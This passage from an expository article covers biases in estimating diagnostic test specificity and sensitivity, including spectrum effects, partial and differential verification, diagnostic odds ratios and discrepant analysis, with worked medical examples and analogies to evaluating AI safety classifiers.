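| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon) | 12 | 8 | 33% |
| Non-cancerous illness outside the gut | 13 | 12 | 8% |

The improved assay found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Its specificity was 86% among 14 healthy people and 26% among 38 patients with inflamed bowels. Tissue from those patients showed no malignancy, so undiagnosed tumours are unlikely to explain the low figure. The groups are small, but chance alone does not account for the gap. The 12 correct results out of 14 are compatible with a true specificity as low as about 57%, and the 10 out of 38 are compatible with one no higher than about 43%. Doctors testing for bowel cancer are much more likely to see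 people with bowel trouble than healthy volunteers, so the figure from healthy people overstates specificity in practice.

Results varied even among groups of patients with colitis. LeBel and colleagues describe another group's study in which only one of 41 colitis patients tested positive, and surgeons found a cancer in that patient, so the test was right about all 41. LeBel and colleagues thought their own results might have differed because their patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other group's were outpatients. The patient with cancer also illustrates contamination, because without the operation a correct detection would have been recorded as a false alarm.

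Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, measured CEA in 956 elderly people from the general population of Busselton, Australia, and reviewed their health records over the next four years. Six of the 44 people who tested positive died of cancers associated with CEA, and 18 of the 912 who tested negative developed such cancers. Counting everyone else as cancer-free gives a sensitivity of only about 25% and a specificity of about 96%, although they used a higher cut-off than the Cleveland doctors, which also reduces false alarms.

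Stevens and colleagues also examined 21 people who had tested positive but still seemed well, and found two hidden cancers. They report no such examination of people who had tested negative. Adding the two cancers raises sensitivity to 31% but specificity by only about 0.2 percentage points, as expected when investigators look harder at the positives. The specificity of 96% was too low for screening, since only eight of the 44 positive results came from people found to have cancer, even counting the two extra cases. Stevens and colleagues concluded that screening by CEA alone would have to wait for a better test.

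Later researchers settled on much lower figures. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* (2016) gives a pooled sensitivity of 53% and specificity of 86% for CEA in colorectal cancer. The choice of controls remains a problem. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer* (2026) lists as a limitation that some studies used healthy controls and others used patients with benign bowel disease.

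The infection test uses nitroblue tetrazolium, a dye that darkens inside white blood cells that are active against bacteria. *The Histochemical Nitroblue Tetrazolium Reduction Test in the Differential Diagnosis* covers 296 people with and without infections. The share of darkened cells was raised in 83% of patients with acute bacterial infections. Among uninfected people, high values were frequent in haemophiliacs and in patients with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease) and their relatives, but occurred in only 4% of the other patients. The 96% specificity therefore excludes the groups in which the test often gives false positives, and it would mislead a doctor testing a haemophiliac for infection.

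### The same smear test in two kinds of clinic

The CEA studies differed in their laboratories and cut-offs as well as their patients, so they cannot isolate the effect of the patients. Elie and Coste came closer with the Pap smear, in which a pathologist looks for abnormal cells from the cervix. They reanalysed a French study of 1,781 women, of whom 1,320 had come for routine screening and 461 had come to a referral clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear. All the women had the reference standard, which was colposcopy (a magnified examination of the cervix), followed by a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Pathologists read each smear twice, once in normal working conditions and once without knowing the woman's history.

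| Setting | Share with lesions | Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5% | Routine | 70% | 94% |
| Screening | 5% | Blind | 75% | 92% |
| Referral clinic | 62% | Routine | 93% | 60% |
| Referral clinic | 62% | Blind | 89% | 77% |

In routine reading, the smear wrongly flagged 6% of healthy women at screening and 40% of healthy women in the referral clinics. Unchecked negatives cannot explain the difference, because every woman had a colposcopy. The healthy women in the referral clinics had already had one abnormal smear, so they were hard negatives, like the toxicology students who set off a guard model. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes this as the typical pattern, in which a test's sensitivity falls and its specificity rises when doctors move it from a high-risk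 population to a low-risk one.

Applying the sensitivity and specificity measured in referral clinics to screening, or the reverse, gives a badly wrong idea of what a positive result means. When 5% of screened women have lesions, the share of positive smears that are correct is about 40% using the screening figures and about 12% using the referral clinics' figures.

Elie and Coste call any such variation in sensitivity or specificity a spectrum effect, and use "spectrum bias" only for variation that also changes the likelihood ratios. Doctors multiply the odds of disease before a test by the likelihood ratio for its result to get the odds afterward. The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, was 12.3 at screening and 2.3 in the referral clinics. The negative likelihood ratio is the false negative rate divided by specificity.

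In the regression analysis of the routine readings, the woman's age fell into the first category and the type of clinic into the second. Specificity was 92% in women under 35 and 87% in older women, but age had no detectable independent effect on the likelihood ratios after adjustment for the clinic and for infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of cervical cancer.

The distinction is useful for deciding which differences matter to a doctor, but it is less clean than it looks, because the two likelihood ratios together fix the specificity:

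specificity = (positive ratio − 1) ÷ (positive ratio − negative ratio)

A real change in specificity must change at least one of the likelihood ratios. If a study finds a spectrum effect without spectrum bias, the change in the ratios must have been too small for the study to detect.

The blind readings separate the effect of differences between the women in the two settings from the effect of what the pathologists knew. Blinding cut the gap in specificity from 34 percentage points to 15. Much of the smear's poor specificity in referral clinics therefore seems to have arisen because pathologists knew about the earlier abnormal result and were more likely to see another.

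Ransohoff and Feinstein had raised a related concern about the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues recount their example, a 1975 comparison of Doppler ultrasound with venography (an X-ray of the veins) for detecting clots in the leg. The investigators did not say that the venograms were read independently of the ultrasound results. People who know a test's result can be influenced by it when they interpret the reference standard, which makes both sensitivity and specificity come out too high.

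Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give a clearer example from a study of acute heart failure. Two cardiologists decided which patients had the condition by reading charts that included the chest X-ray. The best clinical predictor of their verdict was an enlarged heart on the X-ray, but this mainly shows how much weight they gave that finding.

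### Correcting for the patients nobody checked

Checking only patients who already look ill can make a useful sign appear worthless. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of pain in the lower right of the abdomen as a sign of appendicitis in children. All 1,366 children had undergone surgery, because the reference standard was seeing an inflamed appendix. The pain had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%. Surgeons rarely operate on a child without that pain, so the study was missing nearly all the children who would have been true negatives.

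Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for this problem in 1983. It estimates how many people in each row of the two-by-two table have the disease, then computes sensitivity and specificity from those estimates. The hypothetical scan study from Cronin and Vickers shows the steps.

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Share with cancer | Estimated cancers | Estimated healthy |
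|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7% | 67 | 33 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 50 | 350 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | | 117 | 383 |

The analyst calculates the share of biopsied patients who had cancer, separately for abnormal and normal scans, then applies each share to everyone with that scan result, whether or not they had a biopsy. This gives 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. Corrected sensitivity is then 67 of 117, or 57%, and corrected specificity is 350 of 383, or 91%.

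The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy, in which case statisticians call the unknown diagnoses "missing at random". Doctors seldom decide on the scan result alone. The 40 patients who had a biopsy despite a normal scan may well have had worrying symptoms, in which case cancer was rarer among the other 360. If none of those 360 had cancer, the true sensitivity would be 93% and the true specificity 92%. The assumption about normal scans therefore greatly affects the estimate of sensitivity but barely changes the estimate of specificity.

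The 25 patients with abnormal scans and no biopsy affect specificity more. Specificity would be 87.5% if none of them had cancer and 93% if all of them did.

Pavlou and colleagues give a real example of how much the correction can change specificity. Miller and colleagues (2002) studied SPECT, a scan of blood flow in the heart muscle, as a test for coronary artery disease. Among patients who went on to angiography, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 13%. The Begg–Greenes correction changed sensitivity to 65% and specificity to 67%. The uncorrected specificity would suggest that the scan gave a false alarm for 87% of patients without the disease.

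The corrected figures still depend on how doctors chose patients for angiography. Cronin and Vickers report that only 97 of the 6,745 patients with negative scans had angiography, and 32 of those 97 had disease. This high rate suggests that their doctors had other reasons for concern. If the analysis did not fully account for those reasons, it overestimated the number of missed cases and underestimated specificity. Doctors may also have sent the sickest of the patients with positive scans, which would make the specificity estimate too high.

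### Prostate cancer and the missing false negatives

The corrected heart-scan figures were at least numerically stable because the study found 32 false negatives. Cronin and Vickers calculate that sensitivity would have been 68% with 25 false negatives and 62% with 40. Many screening studies find very few false negatives, so their corrected figures are less stable. In a study of HPV testing on self-collected swabs, 122 of 435 women had a colposcopy, and none of those examined after a negative test had the disease. The corrected sensitivity was 100%, but a single false negative would have reduced it to 70%.

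To measure the instability, Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 people, 10% of them ill, and a test with a true AUC of 0.750. They hid the diagnoses of 90% of the people, mostly those with low test results, and applied the correction. In five trials on the same data, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. In each trial, they kept the diagnoses of 40 to 65 people in the lower half of the test results, and between zero and four of those people were ill.

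Over 2,000 trials the average was 0.758, close to the true value, but the middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. They estimate that a partly verified study of 5,000 people is about as precise as a fully verified one of 100. Checking more people did not help if it found no more false negatives. When 60% of the people had a diagnosis but almost none of those with low test results did, the range was still 0.552 to 0.819.

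Prostate cancer screening offers a rare chance to compare such a correction with results from men whose doctors checked the negatives. Doctors measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and recommend a biopsy only above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Punglia and colleagues (2003) had PSA results for 6,691 men, of whom 705 had a biopsy, and corrected for the missing biopsies. For men under 60, they reported an AUC of 0.86 and a corrected sensitivity of 100% at a cut-off of 0.9, which implies that the biopsies found no cancer in any man under 60 with a lower PSA. Cronin and Vickers estimate that about 2,300 men under 60 had a PSA below 0.9. One cancer among them would have reduced the corrected sensitivity at that cut-off to 80% and the AUC to 0.78.

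Men in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial had biopsies whatever their PSA level. Using the trial's data, Cronin and Vickers estimate that well over 100 of those 2,300 men had cancer, whereas the correction had implied that none did. The estimate applies results from one group of men to another, so the exact number is uncertain, but the correction clearly overstated sensitivity.

The effect on specificity, which was about 55% at that cut-off, was much smaller. Moving 100 men from the healthy group to the sick one lowers it to about 54%. Cronin and Vickers advise against computing corrected figures for PSA levels at which no man had a biopsy. They suggest that investigators plan to check a random sample of people who test negative, large enough to contain some false negatives. A safety team that reads 50 random unflagged chats and finds nothing harmful is in the same position as Punglia and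 colleagues, and its corrected sensitivity of 100% means very little.

### A weaker check for the negatives

The Prospective Investigation of Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis (PIOPED), published in 1990, used differential verification. It compared lung scans with angiography for detecting clots in the lungs. According to Pavlou and colleagues, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography. The other 74 went a year without any evidence of a clot.

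Among the 57 patients, a negative scan was correct 91% of the time, which implies about five missed clots. Counting the other 74 patients as free of clots raises the figure to 96%. The investigators concluded that the true figure was between the two, probably closer to 96%. Specificity, which is a separate measure, would be too low if the 74 were left out and at most slightly too high if they were all counted as free of clots.

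Kohn and colleagues explain why a disease that can go away by itself inflates both sensitivity and specificity under differential verification. If a patient has a small clot that will soon dissolve, the scan is counted as correct whatever it shows. If the scan is positive, the patient has angiography at once, doctors find the clot, and the result counts as a true positive. If the scan is negative, the patient goes home, the clot dissolves, and the result counts as a true negative.

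The opposite happens with a disease that becomes detectable only later. Immediate examination after a positive test misses the disease, so the result is counted as a false positive. Follow-up after a negative test finds it, so the result is counted as a false negative. Sensitivity and specificity both come out too low. There is no bias if the two standards agree for every patient. Safety teams use two standards when they review a flagged account immediately but judge an unflagged one by whether anyone later complains. Like the clot that dissolves, a fraudster who gives up before the first complaint can be counted as a true positive if flagged and a true negative if not.

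### Heart attacks and hidden reasons for testing

The electrocardiogram study by Schubert and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows what can happen when a model has no information about why patients were tested. The study's three models predicted treatment for a blocked artery well among patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, but did worse than chance at ranking untested patients. The tested patients were an unusual minority. Doctors ordered catheterisation in 2,437 emergency visits, while 65,854 visits led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

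In a second experiment, they trained separate models for different diagnoses on 13,589 patients in Chongqing who had all undergone angiography, then applied the models to the untested emergency patients. The models for three kinds of heart attack ranked those patients fairly well by their risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days, with AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart that can leave the electrocardiogram normal, had an AUC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients it scored highest, 5.7% had an event, compared with 34.3% of the tenth it scored lowest.

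Schubert and colleagues report no specificities, but their risk figures allow a rough estimate. About 12.7% of the untested emergency visits were followed by an event. If a hospital flagged the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the angina model would have a specificity of about 89% and a sensitivity of about 5%. The model for completely blocked arteries, whose top tenth had an event rate of 30.5%, would have a specificity of about 92% and a sensitivity of about 24%. The specificities differ by only three points, even though the angina model ranks patients backwards and the other model ranks them usefully. When a classifier flags few cases and most cases are negative, its specificity will be high almost regardless of which cases it flags.

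They also used a simulation to test whether statistical correction could repair a model trained on selectively tested patients. The uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.378 among untested patients. Weighting the tested patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the model's inputs, did not change this. Adding a clinical sign that had also guided testing, but was not among those inputs, to the estimate raised the AUC to 0.638. The Begg–Greenes correction has the same weakness because it adjusts only for what the test result predicts about who gets checked. A safety team can make a fuller correction possible by recording why a reviewer opened each conversation.

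## Comparisons across hundreds of diagnostic studies

Researchers estimate how large errors like the one in the carcinoembryonic antigen studies usually are by using meta-analyses, each of which collects many studies of the same test. Within each meta-analysis, they compare the studies that have a particular design flaw with those that don't, then average the differences across all the meta-analyses. They compare only studies of the same test because a flaw that happened to be common in studies of good tests would otherwise seem to raise accuracy.

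### The diagnostic odds ratio

These comparisons need a single number for accuracy, and researchers generally use the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it. It follows from the two-by-two table:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) ÷ (false positives × false negatives)

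If a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, four sick people test positive for every one who tests negative, and nine healthy people test negative for every one who tests positive. The diagnostic odds ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. A test that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1.

The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the odds ratio in studies with a flaw divided by the odds ratio in studies without it. If flawed studies of this test gave an average odds ratio of 72 and sound ones gave 36, the relative ratio would be 2, and the flaw would make the test look better than it is. A relative ratio below 1 means that the flaw makes the test look worse.

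### Two large comparisons

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, applied this method to 218 test evaluations from 184 studies. Only 15 of the evaluations met all eight methodological criteria. The largest effect was in studies that recruited people with the disease and a separate control group, instead of a single group of patients from ordinary practice. The relative diagnostic odds ratio for these studies was 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

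Pavlou and colleagues describe this result as a threefold overestimate of diagnostic performance, which is easy to misread because the factor of three applies to the odds ratio. For the test with an odds ratio of 36, tripling gives an apparent odds ratio of 108. If all of the increase came from the healthy controls, apparent specificity would rise from 90% to 96.4%. If it all came from the sick patients, apparent sensitivity would rise from 80% to 92.3% and the specificity estimate would be correct.

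Anne Rutjes and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2006 with 31 newer meta-analyses covering 487 studies, none of which were in the earlier comparison. Only one study had no deficiencies. They examined 15 design features at once and allowed the effect of each flaw to differ from test to test, which gives wider but more realistic confidence intervals.

| Design feature | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
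|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients and separate controls | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3), for severe cases and healthy controls |
| Different reference standards for different patients | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | About 1.6, not significant |
| Some results never verified | No effect found | No consistent effect |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | No effect found | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) |
| Data collected retrospectively | No effect found | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) |

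The 4.9 estimate for severe cases and healthy controls comes from five studies in two meta-analyses. The overestimate was large in the meta-analysis on a laboratory assay for gram-negative bacterial infection and much smaller in the one on a questionnaire about alcohol problems. Because the two effects differ so much, their average is a poor guide to how healthy controls would affect the results of another test.

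By contrast, studies that recruited people because a doctor had referred them for the test gave odds ratios half as high as studies that recruited everyone with certain symptoms (0.5, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9). Rutjes and colleagues suspect that patients who are obviously ill or obviously well don't get the test. The studies would then be missing the easy true positives and true negatives, so their estimates of sensitivity and specificity would be too low.

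### Errors that an odds ratio hides

Neither team found a consistent effect of partial verification, even though dropping the unchecked people in Alonzo's example cut specificity from 90% to 47%. The explanation lies in the odds ratio, which the table gives for the same 1,000 people.

| Treatment of the 747 unchecked people | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diagnoses known | 80% | 90% | 36 |
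| Unchecked people dropped | 98% | 47% | 36 |
| Unchecked people counted as healthy | 98% | 90.2% | 368 |

Dropping the unchecked people removes nine-tenths of both the true negatives and the false negatives. True negatives are in the numerator of the odds ratio and false negatives are in the denominator, so the losses cancel. The odds ratio stays at 36, even though specificity falls by 43 percentage points. Counting the unchecked people as healthy instead raises the odds ratio tenfold but leaves specificity almost exactly right.

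A relative diagnostic odds ratio therefore cannot show whether a flaw has distorted specificity. Lijmer and colleagues report a ratio of 2.2 for differential verification, which could come mostly from false negatives that a weak second check failed to find. Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge that the odds ratio may be insensitive to opposing changes in sensitivity and specificity, and they call for studies of each separately.

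### Measuring specificity separately

They had already presented one such comparison, covering 49 meta-analyses and 705 studies, in an abstract at the 2003 Cochrane Colloquium. The 218 evaluations in the first large comparison and the 487 studies in the second also total 705, so the abstract probably combines those two datasets and adds no independent evidence.

Differential verification was the only flaw with a statistically significant effect. It raised specificity by a factor of 1.4 (interval 1.0 to 1.9) and the diagnostic odds ratio by 1.8 (1.0 to 3.1). The 1.4 must be a ratio of odds, because multiplying any specificity above about 71% by 1.4 would give more than 100%. A true specificity of 90% would then be measured as about 92.6%, and one of 99% as about 99.3%. The two factors imply that the odds of a correct positive rose by a factor of about 1.3, so somewhat more than half of the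 distortion was in specificity.

This is fairly direct evidence that checking some patients against a different reference standard inflates specificity, though the interval extends down to no effect. Rutjes and colleagues suggest in their 2006 paper that the second standard may share some of the test's mistakes. The effects of the other flaws, including separate controls and partial verification, on sensitivity and specificity were not significant, and they varied so much between meta-analyses that the abstract calls them difficult to predict.

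Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues tallied what individual papers found about each kind of bias in *Updating QUADAS*. Of 30 papers on partial verification, 12 reported higher sensitivity and lower specificity, the pattern that results from dropping unchecked patients. In a review of prostate-specific antigen tests, as the arithmetic predicts, partial verification raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, but both measures rose when the analysts counted unverified negative results as true negatives. Of seven papers that compared case-control designs with cohorts, only one reported higher specificity, partly because several gave no separate figure for it.

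A later version of this work, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013), found consistent evidence that case-control designs, partial verification and differential verification affect accuracy. The effects were generally larger on sensitivity than on specificity.

Antibody tests for chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, show why even a small effect on specificity matters. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* pools results by study design for IgM, an antibody that appears early in an infection, and IgG, which appears later. The comparison group contains cohort studies and some studies of mixed design.

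| Antibody and study design | Evaluations | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgM, case-control | 10 | 93.1% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| IgM, cohort or mixed | 38 | 83.2% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| IgG, case-control | 6 | 95.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| IgG, cohort or mixed | 9 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5.4% |

For IgM, sensitivity differs by ten percentage points and specificity by only three, but the false positive rate is more than five times as high in the cohort and mixed studies. For IgG, the design made no detectable difference to sensitivity, so nearly all of the distortion was in specificity. The exact size of that distortion is uncertain, since the interval around the 99.8% runs from 84.1% to 100%. These comparisons are also between different studies, which may have used different brands of test as well as different controls.

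Tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, show a similar gap. *A Systematic Review of High Quality Diagnostic Tests for Chagas Disease* found specificity of 99% and sensitivity of 96% on blood bank samples, compared with 96% and 88% in field studies. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Easy negatives, such as healthy controls, inflate specificity only when the real population contains harder negatives that trigger the test. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* includes four studies whose controls were people not suspected of having tuberculosis. Excluding those studies left five with a pooled specificity of 99% and changed overall performance little. A likely reason is that these assays detect the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium, which patients with other spinal diseases don't have. Carcinoembryonic antigen, by contrast,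 also rises in people with inflamed bowels.

Sampling the sick and the healthy separately is also fine, provided they come from the same population. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* used a cohort of patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The researchers repeatedly drew controls from the patients in the cohort who turned out not to have a clot. Averaged over 100 simulations, the accuracy estimates were similar to those from the full cohort. A safety team could likewise measure specificity on a modest sample of harmless chats if it drew them at random from the traffic the classifier will screen.

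### Reporting rules and risk-of-bias checks

Medical researchers responded to this evidence with two kinds of checklist. STARD, by Bossuyt and colleagues, is a guideline for reporting a study. Its 2015 version has 30 items, several of which concern negatives. Authors should state how they recruited participants, how they handled missing reference standard results, and which other conditions the people without the disease had. That last item would reveal a control group of healthy volunteers. But STARD covers only reporting, so a study that verified none of its negatives can still comply if its authors report this.

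Reviewers use the University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* to rate the risk of bias in other researchers' studies across four areas: patient selection, the test being evaluated, the reference standard, and patient flow and timing. For each area they answer set questions with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The questions most relevant to negatives are whether the study avoided a case-control design, whether every patient received a reference standard, whether all of them received the same one, and whether the analysis included all patients. A "no" flags a possible bias, and reviewers then decide whether the risk is high. The background document for *QUADAS-2* warns against adding up the answers into a quality score.

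Readers cannot tell from a high-risk rating whether the bias raised or lowered an accuracy estimate. While preparing the tool, Whiting and colleagues noted that judging the direction and size of the bias requires knowing how many patients went unverified, what their test results were, and whether the analysts dropped them, classified them or corrected for them. QUADAS-2 has a space for describing unverified patients, but the rating is only "low", "high" or "unclear". *Quadas-3* (2026), its successor, has reviewers describe an ideal trial of the test and then rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of the study as a whole. Separate ratings should help when one estimate in a paper rests on verified negatives and another does not.

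*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum that researchers should report when the test is an AI system.

### How well recent studies comply

Compliance with study design standards was poor before AI tools became common. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* covers 287 validation studies of formulas that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk. Only a quarter met four or more of the desired design characteristics, and that share did not rise over time. More than a fifth of the studies of diagnostic rules used a case-control design.

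Recent reviews of AI tools describe similar problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Rotator Cuff Tear Detection* applied QUADAS-2 to 19 studies of software that reads shoulder scans and rated four as low risk, 13 as raising some concerns and two as high risk. *Automated Analysis of Pelvic Radiographs for Hip Dysplasia Screening Using Artificial Intelligence* found that the most common faults in the studies it reviewed were not recruiting patients consecutively and not fixing the threshold in advance. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results tends to inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

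Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, reviewed 49 studies of thyroid nodules with inconclusive cell samples. They rated 31 as high risk for flow and timing, mainly because only patients who had surgery received a definite diagnosis. No AI study fully met STARD-AI. Of the 27 studies scored on it, 12 satisfied the item on how data were split for training and testing, and none satisfied the item on decision thresholds.

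Cortes and colleagues advise treating the AI accuracy figures as upper bounds. That is sound advice for sensitivity, which partial verification inflates, but less safe for specificity, which averaged 77% for AI-assisted ultrasound (range 45.5% to 93.4%). Undisclosed thresholds and poorly separated training data could have made the specificity figures too high, but leaving out the patients who never had surgery would have made them too low. The review does not give enough information to tell which effect was larger.

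Combining several kinds of test can worsen selection bias. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that datasets restricted to patients with complete results may exclude the low-risk nodules that matter most when the aim is to avoid biopsies. Without many of the easiest true negatives, an evaluation will probably understate the specificity a clinic would see if it used the software on everyone.

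## Re-checking only the disagreements

Evaluators who suspect that some of their labels are wrong often re-check the cases where the classifier and the label disagree, correct the labels that look mistaken, and recompute the accuracy. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. It takes little work because disagreements are usually a small share of all cases, and a flagged message labelled harmless is an obvious place to look for a wrong label. But it doesn't correct wrong labels that the classifier agrees with.

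### What the re-check can change

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Nobody re-checks it | May become a true positive |
| Not flagged | May become a true negative | Nobody re-checks it |

Suppose reviewers decide that *x* of the false positives were really harmful and that *y* of the false negatives were really harmless. The new figures are

resolved sensitivity = (true positives + *x*) ÷ (true positives + *x* + false negatives − *y*)

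resolved specificity = (true negatives + *y*) ÷ (true negatives + *y* + false positives − *x*)

Each correction turns one of the classifier's recorded errors into a success, so sensitivity and specificity can only rise or stay the same, whether or not the corrections are right. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) add in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that the higher figures may be closer to the truth, because an imperfect reference standard usually makes a test look worse than it is.

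Re-checking only the disagreements can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy even when every original label is correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 correctly labeled messages are harmful, and a classifier flags 80 of the harmful messages and 90 of the harmless ones. Reviewers re-read the 110 disagreements and sometimes change a correct label to match the classifier.

| Re-check of the 110 disagreements | Sensitivity | Specificity |
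|---|---|---|
| None (the true figures) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong one time in ten | 83.2% | 90.9% |
| Wrong three times in ten | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| Decided by tossing a coin | 92.6% | 94.8% |

The coin flips change the labels of 45 false positives to harmful and 10 false negatives to harmless. All 55 changes are mistakes, and they cut the measured false positive rate from 10% to 5.2%. The classifier's measured performance improves as reviewers make more of these mistakes.

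### The chlamydia dispute

Discrepant analysis became controversial in the 1990s, when laboratories began to diagnose chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, with amplification tests. These tests copy the bacterium's genetic material until there is enough to detect. The established standard was culture, growing the bacterium from a swab. Culture rarely finds chlamydia in an uninfected person but misses many infections, so, as with campylobacter, it makes a more sensitive test look less specific than it is. Investigators therefore ran a further test on the specimens that were positive by amplification but negative by culture. They counted the confirmed positives as infected and recalculated sensitivity and specificity.

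*The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996), a short criticism in the *Lancet*, opened the dispute. The central objection, set out in Hadgu's later article *Discrepant analysis*, is that a new test should play no part in deciding who is truly infected. In discrepant analysis it does, because its result determines which patients are re-checked.

The defence of discrepant analysis was that using culture alone distorted the results more. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) compared the bias from the two methods under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. It concluded that discrepant analysis biases specificity only slightly, and generally less than culture does. However, the sensitivity estimate from discrepant analysis depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or a little lower.

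A hypothetical example shows why both conclusions are plausible. Of 10,000 people, 500 are infected. Culture detects 70% of the infections and never gives a false positive. The new test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the two tests miss infections independently, and the confirmatory test is always right.

| Standard used to score the new test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
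| The truth | 90% | 99.0% |
| Culture alone | 90% | 97.6% |
| Culture, plus a re-test of specimens positive only by the new test | 92.8% | 99.0% |

Culture alone misclassifies 135 correct detections as false alarms, and the re-test corrects this. Resolved sensitivity is too high, however, because 15 infections that both tests missed remain in the healthy group. If culture also gave a false positive for one healthy person in a hundred, resolved specificity would still be 99.0%, but resolved sensitivity would drop to 77.8% because 94 uninfected people would count as infections the new test missed.

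The specificity result depends on the confirmatory test being right. If that test is another amplification test, it may repeat the new test's mistakes, for instance when stray genetic material has contaminated the specimen. In the example, the new test wrongly flags 95 healthy people. If the confirmatory test also flagged 60 of them, specificity would appear to be 99.6%, and the false positive rate would appear to be less than half its true value. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, argued that near-perfect specificity obtained this way should be suspect.

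*Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia* (Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues, 2001) avoided part of the problem by estimating the ratio of the new tests' sensitivity to culture's. The unknown number of infected people is the denominator of both sensitivities, so it cancels. In men without symptoms, two amplification tests were 1.45 and 1.49 times as sensitive as culture, with very few false positives. Since no test can detect more than all the infections, a ratio of 1.49 means that culture missed at least about a third of them. The defenders were therefore right that culture was a poor standard, but that doesn't make discrepant analysis a sound replacement. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that its bias usually favours the new test, by an amount that depends on the accuracy of all three tests involved.

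### The method in laboratory practice

A study from Delhi shows how far specificity can move. Patel, Sachdev and colleagues (2010), in *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, compared their own amplification test with a fluorescent stain on samples from 274 women. The two methods disagreed on 28 samples, and only those had a third test, which uses probes that bind to the bacterium's genetic material. The third test upheld the amplification test on 11 samples that the stain had missed. Specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6%, so the false positive rate fell from 11.4% to 6.4% without any change in the amplification test's results. (The printed counts add up to 278 samples, not 274, so the percentages cannot be checked exactly.)

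Patel and colleagues counted a sample as infected if any two methods found chlamydia, so the new test's own result helped decide whether it was correct. They used a similar rule when they compared the new test with a commercial amplification kit on another 319 samples. In that comparison, the extra tests on disputed samples were also amplification tests, aimed at other chlamydia genes. Some of the rise in specificity is probably real, because the stain misses infections, but the study cannot show how much.

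Researchers have long known about this problem. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. Some laboratories still use it. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, an evaluation in Chinese hospitals, reports specificities of 98.3% to 100% after resolving disagreements by DNA sequencing. For chlamydia in urine, sequencing agreed with the new test on only 3 of 11 disputed samples. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* follows a better practice by reporting the results of re-testing disputed samples without changing the original accuracy figures.

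### Re-labelling in safety evaluation

Developers of safety classifiers have adopted the same method, usually without its medical name. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two models from the company Astroware that screen users' prompts according to a written "constitution" defining what counts as harmful. Reviewers used that constitution to judge 1,420 cases in which a model disagreed with the benchmark's label. They found 731 wrong labels, 648 model errors and 41 cases too ambiguous to settle.

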